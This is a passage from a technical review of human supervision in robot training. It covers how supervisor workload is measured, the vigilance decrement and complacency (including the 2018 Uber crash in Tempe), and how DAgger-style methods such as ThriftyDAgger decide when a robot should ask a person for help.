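Questionnaires detect large differences in how much steering a person does. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people operated a drilling robot. Their average raw score was 61.7 with full remote control and 32.9 when the robot did part of the work, and scores fell on all six scales. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a group of robots either directly or through a robot that herded the others. The herding robot lowered the average rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. According to the paper, however, short, game-like trials can compress ratings and hide moderate differences, even when performance clearly differs. Most studies of robot supervision use short trials.

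Self-reported workload correlates only moderately with performance. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) examined remote surgery over a poor network connection. People who took longer reported more mental demand, physical demand and frustration (correlations of 0.36 to 0.38), and people who made more errors rated their performance lower (−0.40). At these correlations, each measure accounts for about 13 to 16% of the variation in the other.

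Workload questionnaires do not always reflect differences in task success between interfaces. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) compared a 3D mouse with a virtual-reality controller. When people rotated an object, the mouse gave higher success and lower workload. When they pushed one, the controller gave higher success, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

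Eye and body signals are appealing for supervision because they are available continuously and don't require the person to stop and answer questions. Researchers now collect many at once. For example, *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that displays blinks, facial temperature and skin conductance live while people drive robots.

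The evidence that these signals track workload is weaker than the evidence for questionnaires. Fogelberg and colleagues had people assemble a 3D-printed drone while an ear clip recorded their heartbeats. Completion time, error rate and a one-question effort rating were significantly correlated with each other, but variation in the time between heartbeats was not correlated with any of them. The one-question rating takes about a minute, compared with five to ten for the NASA-TLX, so it may also be more practical for a supervisor who has to get back to a robot.

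Body signals do not agree very well with each other either. In *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Yang and Deng (2026) had 24 people guide a robot arm along a path on a board. Their software estimated workload from the forces people applied, the smoothness of the movement and skin conductance. Averaged over 30-second blocks, the estimate had a correlation of 0.31 with pupil size. That is modest, especially since they had chosen the estimate's weights to fit other participants' pupil data. Within the beginning, middle and end of each four-minute trial, the correlations were only 0.002, 0.11 and 0.07. The software was therefore tracking slow changes over the whole trial, and would be of little use for deciding whether a supervisor can take a request at a given moment.

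Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat better result in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*. Ten people built a gearbox with help from a robot while a camera tracked where they faced and when their hands hesitated. NASA-TLX scores rose with task difficulty, and an index based on the camera's data was significantly associated with heart signals in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues describe the index as a sign of workload-related behaviour, not a direct measure of workload. That seems right for such a small group, but the method is practical because nobody has to wear a sensor.

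In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), sensors recorded people's heart rate, voice and blinks while they did tasks that simulated supervising a team of robots. The "true" workload the system was meant to predict came from a modelling program that calculates how busy a schedule of tasks should make a person. By that definition, a quiet hour has a low workload even if it leaves the supervisor exhausted.

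Fatigue is the largest gap in how effort is measured. When the NASA-TLX's developers tested it, participants seemed to treat fatigue as separate from workload. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study in which people operated a robot over a very long distance, may have picked up some fatigue. Overall workload was low and steady, but mental demand was about 15% higher in the second session, and the paper suggests that longer use might tire people. Mental demand was the only one of the six scales to change significantly, so the increase could also be chance.

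A single rating at the end of a session is a poor measure of a supervisor's effort. It is unclear whether such ratings reflect the hardest moment, the average load or the total load over time, and one supervision session can have a lower average but a higher total than another. For example, two hours of watching at a load of 20 has a third of the average load of 20 minutes of steering at 60, but twice the total.

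## How well do people keep watch, and what do they miss?

Two hours of light watching may tire a supervisor and may also make them worse at the job. In human-gated training, the supervisor corrects the robot only after noticing that an attempt is going wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, even when each event is easy to see. They call this the vigilance decrement. In robot training it should show up as missed interventions, which are failures that a watching supervisor could have prevented but didn't.

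### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. In his laboratory imitation of their work, observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one equal step per second, and had to report when it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the double jump occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps.

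Detection fell by about 10 to 15% after half an hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to counter the decline by talking to observers. He warned some that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. When he telephoned others after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, conclude that interruptions and feedback on performance help, while urging people to be attentive does not. Because the call both interrupted and encouraged the observers, this result alone cannot show which of the two helped.

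Later research puts most of the fall even earlier, in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90 (McWilliams and Ward, 2021, *Underload on the Road*). The fall is larger when events are harder to see. In an experiment cited in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), ten minutes of watching lowered detection from 97% to 93% for clear targets and from 95% to 83% for faint ones.

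These curves are averages over groups. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow them, and some experiments find no decline at all. A robotics team therefore cannot use the curves to tell when a particular supervisor needs a break.

### Three ways to miss more

A supervisor who catches fewer failures late in a session may have become worse at telling a failing attempt from a sound one. But the supervisor may also see the trouble as well as before and need more convincing before acting. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. It measures the ability to tell the difference as

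d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The amount of evidence a person needs before responding is the criterion. Klein and Feltmate stress a further possibility, that the person has simply stopped looking for part of the time.

In the invented example below, a supervisor's detection rate falls from 84% to 69%. The false alarm rate gives some indication of why.

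| Supervisor's state | Failures noticed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, more reluctant to act | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, less able to tell the difference | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

The last row looks like a mixture of reluctance and lost ability, so inattention is hard to identify from scores alone. Researchers have disagreed about the pattern since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect them. One early suggestion was that reluctance dominates when events come slowly and ability falls when they come quickly. More recently, some researchers have questioned whether ability falls much at all, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the experiments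 that d′ is hard to estimate.

These problems need different remedies. A supervisor who is reluctant to intervene may need to hear that an unnecessary takeover does less harm than a broken gripper. Better camera views would help someone who can no longer tell a good grasp from a poor one, but not someone who isn't watching.

### Overload and underload

Overload and underload theories explain the decrement in opposite ways. According to overload theories, watching for something rare is hard work that drains a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. These theories correctly predict that the decline is often steeper when the task is harder or the person is short of sleep. According to underload theories, watching is so monotonous that people stop engaging and their minds wander. This fits the findings that people sometimes do worse on an easy watch than when doing two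 tasks at once, and that they report more stray thoughts as time passes.

It is unclear what the limited resource is. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and concentrated work. They suggest that long concentration instead strengthens connections between neurons, which sleep then scales back. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain with a limited resource, since a few words of encouragement should not restore one that has run out. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one possible answer, which is that brain cells keep a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, and may draw on it when the task seems worth the effort. There is little evidence so far that this reserve affects the decrement.

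In other theories, the resource stays constant and people change how they use it. In the opportunity-cost model, a person unconsciously weighs the benefit of continuing a task against the benefit of doing something else. This seems to fit robot supervision well, because watching the policy becomes less useful as it improves, while the supervisor's phone stays just as interesting.

Many researchers now accept that both overload and underload occur. They call fatigue from sustained high demand active fatigue, and fatigue from sustained low demand passive fatigue. A supervisor could develop both in one day. Guiding a robot's hand through one delicate insertion after another would cause active fatigue, and rest is the obvious remedy. Watching a policy that nearly always succeeds would cause passive fatigue, and a more engaging task might help as much as rest. Chong and Baldwin treat sleep-related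 fatigue, which depends on the body clock and time awake, as a separate kind.

If this account is right, people should keep watch best under a moderate load. One recent experiment found a pronounced decline under low and high loads and none under a moderate one, but a later study did not reproduce this result.

### Watching a machine that mostly works

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the decrement by imposing long, pointless watches. One study offers some support for this, finding that people's ability to detect signs of cancer in mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, did not decline. Studies of people supervising automation are therefore a better guide to robot training than laboratory tests in which people watch a clock pointer.

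The largest group of such studies concerns cars that steer and keep their distance but need a driver ready to take over. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers, with drives lasting from two minutes to an hour, nearly all in simulators. Drivers generally respond more slowly to an emergency the longer they have supervised the car, and more slowly than people driving manually. In one experiment, 184 people took a 35-minute drive, and their sense of engagement fell further if they used the automation. In another, Chong and Baldwin had 20 people monitor a simulated automated car for 42.5 minutes. They report that the participants' pupils narrowed, their minds wandered more by the end, and their reactions to an occasional sound tended to slow.

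Drivers also tend to report a lower workload on the NASA-TLX after an automated drive, so a low score may come from a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. The review is limited as evidence about missed interventions because nine of the 20 papers staged a single emergency per drive. This can show that one group reacts more slowly than another, but not how often a driver would miss a failure or how that rate changes over an hour.

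Evidence from air traffic control is consistent with this but less direct. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, had ten professional controllers oversee a simulation based on real traffic at Munich airport. In one 45-minute scenario, automation handled the traffic and the controllers had to intervene only if two aircraft came too close together. An index of vigilance calculated from their brain waves fell significantly from beginning to end. It also fell in a second scenario, in which the system could hand work back to controllers when their brain activity suggested that their attention was flagging.

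However, the index needs careful interpretation because the researchers built it by contrasting the first five minutes of a 15-minute watch with the last five, so it partly detected elapsed time. They also did not report how many conflicts the controllers missed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an older study with better evidence on misses, in which controllers who watched recorded traffic without directing it were poor at detecting conflicts.

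Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effects of a long session from those of a long wait between events. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. The displayed altitude, speed, heading and flap position fluctuated constantly. Occasionally one changed by a larger amount for three seconds, and the participant had to judge whether it changed in the same direction as the previous large change. The wait between large changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds.

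Longer waits led to slower answers. From the trend, the researchers estimated that people took about a quarter of a second longer to answer after the longest wait than after the shortest. After longer waits, people also moved their eyes less and stared longer at one place. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but their answers became no slower and they stayed about 90% accurate.

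That accuracy figure covers only the changes that people answered. The paper puts unanswered changes at about 10% of the total, but it analyses 1,533 answers out of a possible 1,824, which would leave 16% missing. An unanswered event is the most worrying outcome in supervision, and the analysis does not show whether such events became more common. Eye movements are also not ready to serve as an alarm, because at best they correctly predicted whether the next answer would be fast or slow 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

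One study found no decline in performance. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, had 18 people supervise a simulated aircraft that turned left or right to avoid obstacles. In two sessions of about 75 minutes, they judged whether each turn would lead to another collision. They were right 97.6% of the time, and were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Yet they felt much sleepier (their ratings rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale) and more bored.

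The set-up made it hard to perform badly. The system was wrong on 40% of the trials, so people expected errors. The display signalled each decision and then froze until the person answered, and there was a break after every 25 trials. A supervisor watching a robot gets no such prompt and has to spot the problem while the robot keeps moving. Still, the result shows that people can feel tired without performing badly, and it suggests that frequent events, clear prompts and regular breaks can protect performance for more than an hour.

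### Complacency and losing track

People miss failures when they are tired, but they may also decide, reasonably or not, that the machine doesn't need watching. Researchers call uncritical reliance of this kind complacency.

The classic experiment, by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, used a flight simulation with three jobs: tracking a target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Non-pilots who did all three by hand detected over 70% of engine faults. When automation monitored the engines and they had to catch its mistakes while doing the other two jobs, their detection rate dropped substantially. It did not drop for participants whose only job was supervising the automation. Gouraud and colleagues take this as a sign that complacency depends on how people divide their attention, since people with other work move effort away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They suggest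 that mind wandering may have a similar effect when there is no other work, because the freed attention goes to private thoughts.

A human-gated supervisor who answers messages between glances at the robot is in a situation close to Parasuraman's multi-task condition. Reliable systems make it more tempting to look away. Some aviation systems fail about once in 10 million hours of use, and Gouraud and colleagues note that operators of such systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

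A supervisor whose attention has drifted needs time to recover because they have lost track of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor of the ring-threading robot described earlier would need to see that the ring is tilted, understand that it is wedged against the cylinder, and predict that more downward force will make things worse. Someone who looks up halfway through may see the tilt at once and still not know whether the robot is jamming the ring or already correcting it.

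Engineers call losing track in this way the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have not been controlling a system react more slowly and less accurately when they take back control. In robot training, an inattentive supervisor can therefore make a poor correction as well as miss one.

### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented missed intervention occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over if necessary.

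The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

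The operator had been looking at a personal phone for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the collision. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

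Because of the phone, this case is a better example of attention moving to something more rewarding while a machine appears to be working well than of a pure vigilance decrement. It was also a missed request, since the car requested help too late for anyone to give it. Uber's design relied on the operator to notice what the software missed, but gave that person very little to do the rest of the time.

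### Why a better policy is harder to watch

The supervisor in the Tempe car saw mostly correct behaviour, as does the supervisor of a well-trained robot. By design, each round of corrections makes the robot's failures rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory task modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did.

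Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 attempts by a robot and misses failures at the same rates, taking the last case as exactly 1%.

| Attempts that would fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | Attempts watched per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 | 2 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 143 |

The total number of missed failures still falls, so improving the policy is worthwhile. But the supervisor becomes less reliable, and each catch takes about 65 times as much watching as it did at the start. The figures come from still images of luggage, so they illustrate the direction of the change better than its size.

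The effects of rarity and time on task also compound each other. In the main experiment by Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues, dots moved along visible paths towards an object in the middle of the screen and normally turned away before hitting it. Participants had to press a button if a dot of a particular colour failed to turn. This resembles robot supervision more than most vigilance tests do, because the person watches for a departure from expected movement and must act before a collision. In one version, 50% of the dots of that colour failed to turn, and in the other, 6% did. Participants did each version for about 30 minutes.

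At the start, participants missed 29% of the frequent failures and 40% of the rare ones. With frequent failures, their miss rate fell over the first few blocks and levelled off at about 17%. With rare failures, it rose steadily and reached 76% in the last block. Each block of the rare version contained only two failures, so that final figure is imprecise, but the miss rates in the two conditions were clearly different well before then.

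A problem that the supervisor overlooks goes uncorrected, so over many rounds the remaining failures should increasingly be the kind that people are bad at noticing, such as a robot exploring the wrong tunnel without getting stuck. A training method that treats a lack of intervention as approval could even reinforce these failures.

### The missing measurements from robot training

There are very few direct measurements of how tired supervisors get or how often they miss interventions during robot training, and there is no established miss rate. One reason is that the software automatically records every takeover but cannot record a missed intervention. To count those, someone has to review the recordings and judge whether a person could have prevented each failure in time.

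The Q-OIL experiments come closest to answering this question. Supervisors made fewer than half of the takeovers predicted by a model based on lost progress. In some of the other cases, they may not have noticed that the robot was losing progress. In others, they were surely choosing to wait, or the model was wrong. These cases can't be told apart without knowing what the supervisors were looking at.

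The remaining evidence comes from other fields, and how well it applies depends on the stage of training. Early in training, a supervisor's work is much like that of the participants in Somon and colleagues' study. Failures are frequent, the supervisor acts often, and resetting the scene between attempts breaks up the monotony, so vigilance may decline little. Late in training, or when an operator oversees a deployed robot for a whole shift, the work is much closer to monitoring an automated car. Laboratory results suggest that vigilance can fall even in a session as short as Gu and colleagues' with the screwdriver bit. But a supervisor who confirms the result of each attempt has a regular reason to look back at the robot, which Mackworth's observers did not, and nobody has yet measured how much difference this makes.

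## How can a robot judge that it needs help?

A robot that calls its supervisor only when it needs help does not rely on the supervisor staying alert, but its software has to detect problems itself. The software can use the robot's observations, the policy's proposed actions and recordings of earlier attempts. It cannot check with the supervisor first, because that would interrupt them.

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tried three signals: predicted disagreement with the expert, novelty and risk.

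### Disagreement with the expert

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) wanted to reduce the labelling that DAgger requires. They trained a policy to drive a simulated racing car using images from its front camera. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car on the track.

Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second, smaller network that predicts whether the policy's steering is too far from the expert's. A situation counts as unsafe if

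(policy's steering − expert's steering)² > 0.0025

Steering runs from −1 to 1, so this means a difference of more than 0.05. Zhang and Cho chose the threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. The second network learns from recordings of the expert's driving, where the program can calculate the true difference. After that, it makes predictions without consulting the expert, and the expert takes over only when the prediction is "unsafe". Only those steps are added to the training data.

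After learning from the initial demonstrations alone, the policy drove the test tracks perfectly as long as the second network could hand control to the expert program. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the policy drove perfectly by itself, and improved faster than a policy trained with DAgger on the same number of examples. However, the expert program could take over instantly, so the experiment did not test how a person would cope with requests for help.

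Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. A gripper can cross open air by many paths, so it hardly matters if the policy's path differs from the expert's. When the gripper closes on a ring, a difference of a few millimetres can decide whether the attempt succeeds. A single disagreement threshold is likely to be too strict in open air or too lenient at the ring.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

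Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, made a similar objection and proposed using familiarity as a substitute for safety. Experts usually keep their distance from danger, so situations that resemble their demonstrations should be fairly safe, and unfamiliar ones should be riskier. Their rule lets the policy act only if it meets two conditions:

- **Doubt:** the actions proposed by an ensemble of networks vary by less than a set amount.
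- **Discrepancy:** the ensemble's average action differs from the expert's by less than a set amount.

In a comparison on a simulated pendulum that the policy had to keep balanced, each condition could let the policy act in the same share of all possible states (positions and speeds). The doubt condition let it act in states close to the training data, while the discrepancy condition let it act in scattered states, because a half-trained policy agrees with the expert in some states by chance, and some of those were dangerous. On a simulated running robot, the doubt condition also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

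The discrepancy condition also has a practical drawback, because the software needs the expert's action before it can let the policy act. This is easy when the expert is a program, but a person would have to keep steering even when the ensemble's predictions agreed. The doubt condition can run while the supervisor does something else, and it is the one ThriftyDAgger later adopted.

Menda and colleagues acknowledged that familiar situations are not always safe, since some tasks have bottlenecks where even an expert has to come close to failure. They also had no method for choosing the thresholds. Kelly and colleagues took theirs from drivers' takeovers, but this requires a person to watch for a period first. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the right threshold is hard to set in advance, so it fixes a threshold and constrains the ensemble's disagreement to fit it during training.

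### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to request help and to end it, so control can pass back and forth every few steps if the prediction hovers around that threshold. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, applies the same idea to disagreement. It requests help the same way SafeDAgger does, but returns control to the robot only when disagreement falls below a lower threshold, which was a quarter of the upper one in the ring-and-cylinder task.

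Once the supervisor has control, the software no longer needs to predict the difference between the person's action and the policy's proposal, because it can compare the two at every step. LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the person's actions during training, so that the data cover a wider range of nearby situations.

Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. The policy did not learn during the test, so the methods differed only in when the robot got help. The robot succeeded in none of 10 trials alone, two of 10 with SafeDAgger and eight of 10 with LazyDAgger. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot used up its 15 allowed actions because the interventions ended too early to get it through the difficult parts. In the other three, and in both of LazyDAgger's failures, the policy's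 action was far from the person's but the robot never asked for help. Separate thresholds make interventions last longer, but they do not prevent these missed requests.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides

ThriftyDAgger, published later in 2021 by Hoque and colleagues, combines novelty with risk so that a robot can also ask for help in familiar but difficult places. It measures novelty by calculating the variance of the ensemble's proposals for each part of the action and averaging the results. Suppose an action has two parts, sideways and downward movement. If the networks propose sideways movements of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08. If they all propose the same downward movement, its variance is 0, so novelty is 0.04.

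Risk comes from a value function, Q, that estimates the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q's training target is multiplied by 0.9999 for each remaining step. Attempts at the ring task last at most 175 steps, so this discount lowers the estimate by less than 2%, and Q is close to an ordinary probability of success. To keep the estimate up to date, the robot made ten unaided attempts after every 2,000 steps of training.

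The robot asks for help if

novelty > A or risk > B

The supervisor keeps control until

difference < C and risk < D

where the difference is the squared distance between the person's action and the policy's proposal. Asking takes only one bad sign, while handing back requires two good ones. D is also lower than B, which creates a gap like LazyDAgger's.

The software calculates these four thresholds automatically. The user sets a budget for how often the robot may ask for help, such as 1% of steps. The software then looks at all the situations the policy has visited and sets A so that 1% of them had higher novelty. It sets B the same way for risk. D is the median risk, and C is the average difference in the situations the supervisor visited, measured after the policy has trained on them. The software recalculates the thresholds after each attempt.

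### One attempt, step by step

The table below follows an invented attempt at the ring task, with A = 0.03, B = 0.70, C = 0.010 and D = 0.35.

| Step | In control | Situation | Novelty | Risk | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Robot | Reaching for the ring | 0.01 | 0.30 | – | Robot continues |
| 25 | Robot | Ring lies at an unusual angle | 0.04 | 0.45 | – | Robot asks: high novelty |
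| 32 | Person | Gripper lined up with the ring | – | 0.42 | 0.006 | Person continues: risk too high |
| 38 | Person | Ring firmly held | – | 0.28 | 0.005 | Robot regains control |
| 60 | Robot | Ring wedged against the cylinder | 0.01 | 0.81 | – | Robot asks: high risk |
| 66 | Person | Ring free but still tilted | – | 0.33 | 0.020 | Person continues: actions differ |
| 72 | Person | Ring level above the cylinder | – | 0.25 | 0.004 | Robot regains control |

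The robot would not have asked for help at step 25 if it had used only risk, or at step 60 if it had used only novelty, because the networks agree there on an action that doesn't work.

The rule for handing back control also needs both conditions. Without the limit on risk, the robot would have regained control at step 32, before it had grasped the ring. Without the limit on difference, it would have regained control at step 66 and might have wedged the ring again.

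A risk of 0.42 is too low for the robot to ask for help but too high for the supervisor to hand back control. Since D is the median, about half of the situations the policy has visited are too risky for the supervisor to hand back control. This helps explain why ThriftyDAgger's interventions are few but long.

### How well it worked

Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on the ring task and two others. Block stacking, also simulated, was harder because both blocks started in random positions. In cable routing, a real surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded without help.

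| Training method | Ring on cylinder | Block stacking | Cable routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 12 of 15 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 57 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 10 of 15 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 8 of 100 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 31 of 100 | – |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 40 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 3 of 100 | – |
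| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 of 15 |

On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person watched the whole time and chose when to step in. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests for help were as informative as a human expert's choices. But its policy also learned from 56% more human steps (6,840 versus 4,392, including the initial demonstrations), so some of the gain may have come from the extra data. Each method also had only one training run, and another run might have given a different gap.

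The two methods seem to have performed about equally on the other two tasks. In block stacking, ThriftyDAgger did slightly worse than HG-DAgger despite having about 30% more human steps. In cable routing, they had nearly the same amount of human data (1,728 and 1,682 steps), and their success counts differed by only two trials. Matching an attentive supervisor is still a good result, because nobody had to watch the robot between requests.

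The versions with one signal removed also had less human data than the full method, so the missing signal does not fully explain their lower scores. It still makes sense that novelty mattered so much in block stacking, because the value function is reliable only near situations it has learned from. Elsewhere, it may rate a situation as safe without good evidence. Hoque and colleagues found a similar weakness in the ring task when they tested the trained policies with a supervisor on call. The version without novelty rarely asked for help and succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts. The version without risk succeeded in 18, and the full method in all 20.

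### What the budget does and does not limit

In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set the budget for help requests at 1%. Novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, which add up to nearly twice the budget. The total is this high because each signal has its own threshold, which allows requests in 1% of situations. Unless the same situations exceed both thresholds, the robot will ask for help more often than the user intended.

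The run's 84 interventions were 0.84% of its 10,000 steps, but 1.4% of the 5,847 steps in which the robot was in control and could ask for help. If the trigger rates are also shares of robot-controlled steps, the two signals must sometimes have fired together. A user who wants a total limit of 1% could limit each signal to 0.5%.

The budget also does not measure how much help the robot needs. Even a policy that almost never fails has a riskiest 1% of situations. A poor policy may need help in half of its situations, but its thresholds are still set to let it ask in about 1% of them for each signal. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget, for example by lowering it at night, when few operators are available, or setting it higher during training than after deployment.

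### When novelty is misleading

The networks in an ensemble can disagree for harmless reasons. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must travel around a circle to a goal on the far side. Some demonstrations go clockwise and others anticlockwise. At the fork, one network may choose left and another right, so novelty is high even though the situation is familiar and both choices are good.

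Lee and colleagues tested this with diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into a planned series of movements and can represent several distinct solutions. A simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. One policy learned from a single expert program, and the other learned from two, one that tended to turn the block clockwise and one that tended to turn it anticlockwise. The researchers ran each policy 100 times and recorded whether the method would have requested help.

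| Method and training data | Requests in failing attempts | Requests in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one expert | 100% | 89% |
| ThriftyDAgger, one expert | 100% | 98% |
| Ensemble, two experts | 29% | 10% |
| ThriftyDAgger, two experts | 58% | 34% |

With one expert, both methods asked for help almost every time, so their requests carried little information. With two experts, they missed many failures. Lee and colleagues think this is because the training data now contained forks with large disagreements. The software sets its novelty threshold from the disagreement in the data, so the forks raised the threshold, and unfamiliar situations no longer exceeded it. Having several good solutions to a task can therefore lead to missed requests as well as unnecessary ones.

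The opposite problem is that an ensemble's members can agree on a bad action. The networks usually have the same design and learn from overlapping data, so they may make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026), ensemble members often converge to similar functions. When the researchers shifted the reported position of a simulated robot's hand by 3 cm, disagreement between two policies barely revealed the change. Given one normal and one altered starting situation, the disagreement score would be higher for the altered one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

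Even a robot that detected novelty perfectly could misjudge when it needs help. Keller and colleagues altered the lighting, camera images, instructions and objects in simulated household tasks, and compared how easily their novelty scores detected each change with how much the change reduced the success rate. The rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.79, so novelty is a useful guide on average. But mild noise in the camera images was detectable and did no harm. Among the changes that their best score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene that the score detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. A robot that asks for help whenever something looks new will therefore waste some of its supervisor's time and still miss some failures.

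### When risk is misleading

Risk is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but it is harder to learn. The value function needs examples of both success and failure, so the robot has to fail sometimes. In simulation this takes only computing time. During cable routing, the robot made five unaided attempts after every 500 training steps. On a real robot, someone usually has to reset the scene after such attempts. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) point out in *Reward-DAgger* that collecting failures may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

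A high risk estimate also does not mean that a person can help. If the ring has rolled off the table, the chance of success is close to zero whether the policy or a remote supervisor has control. The software would request help, as its rule requires, but the supervisor could do nothing without a hard reset.

Both signals also depend on the current policy. Each round of training changes the ensemble's proposals and the policy's chance of success, so earlier thresholds may no longer be right. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds for this reason, but its signals may still not suit a modern robot. Li and colleagues tried it on a real arm with a large pretrained VLA and four household tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving bread from a toaster to a bowl. It often asked for help during attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds. After two rounds of corrections, the policy's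 success rate had risen by 5 to 15 percentage points on three tasks and fallen by 10 on the other, with 20 trials per test. Several later rules replace these signals, including Li and colleagues' own, which uses an estimate of the robot's progress from video.

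## Can the rule for asking be learned or calibrated?

Older rules for requesting help depend on a number that someone has to choose, such as a disagreement limit or a request budget. Since 2025, researchers have tried to derive the rule from data instead. Some copy a supervisor's takeovers, some set the false-alarm rate in advance, and some look for signs of failure inside the policy's network.

### Copying the supervisor's gate

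Supervisors who choose when to step in do so less often as the robot improves, but a rule with a fixed limit on novelty may go on asking in places the robot has already mastered. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, therefore designed a rule that learns when a supervisor would step in. Their method, AIM, starts with two attempts under ordinary human-gated supervision. From the recordings, the software trains a proxy value function, Q, to estimate how strongly the supervisor would object to action *a* in situation *s*. High values are bad. In every situation where the supervisor had control, training pushes

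- Q(s, the supervisor's action) towards −1
- Q(s, the robot's action) towards +1, if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a limit, ε

The limit is the average squared difference over those situations. The +1 target does not apply when the squared difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is below this limit.

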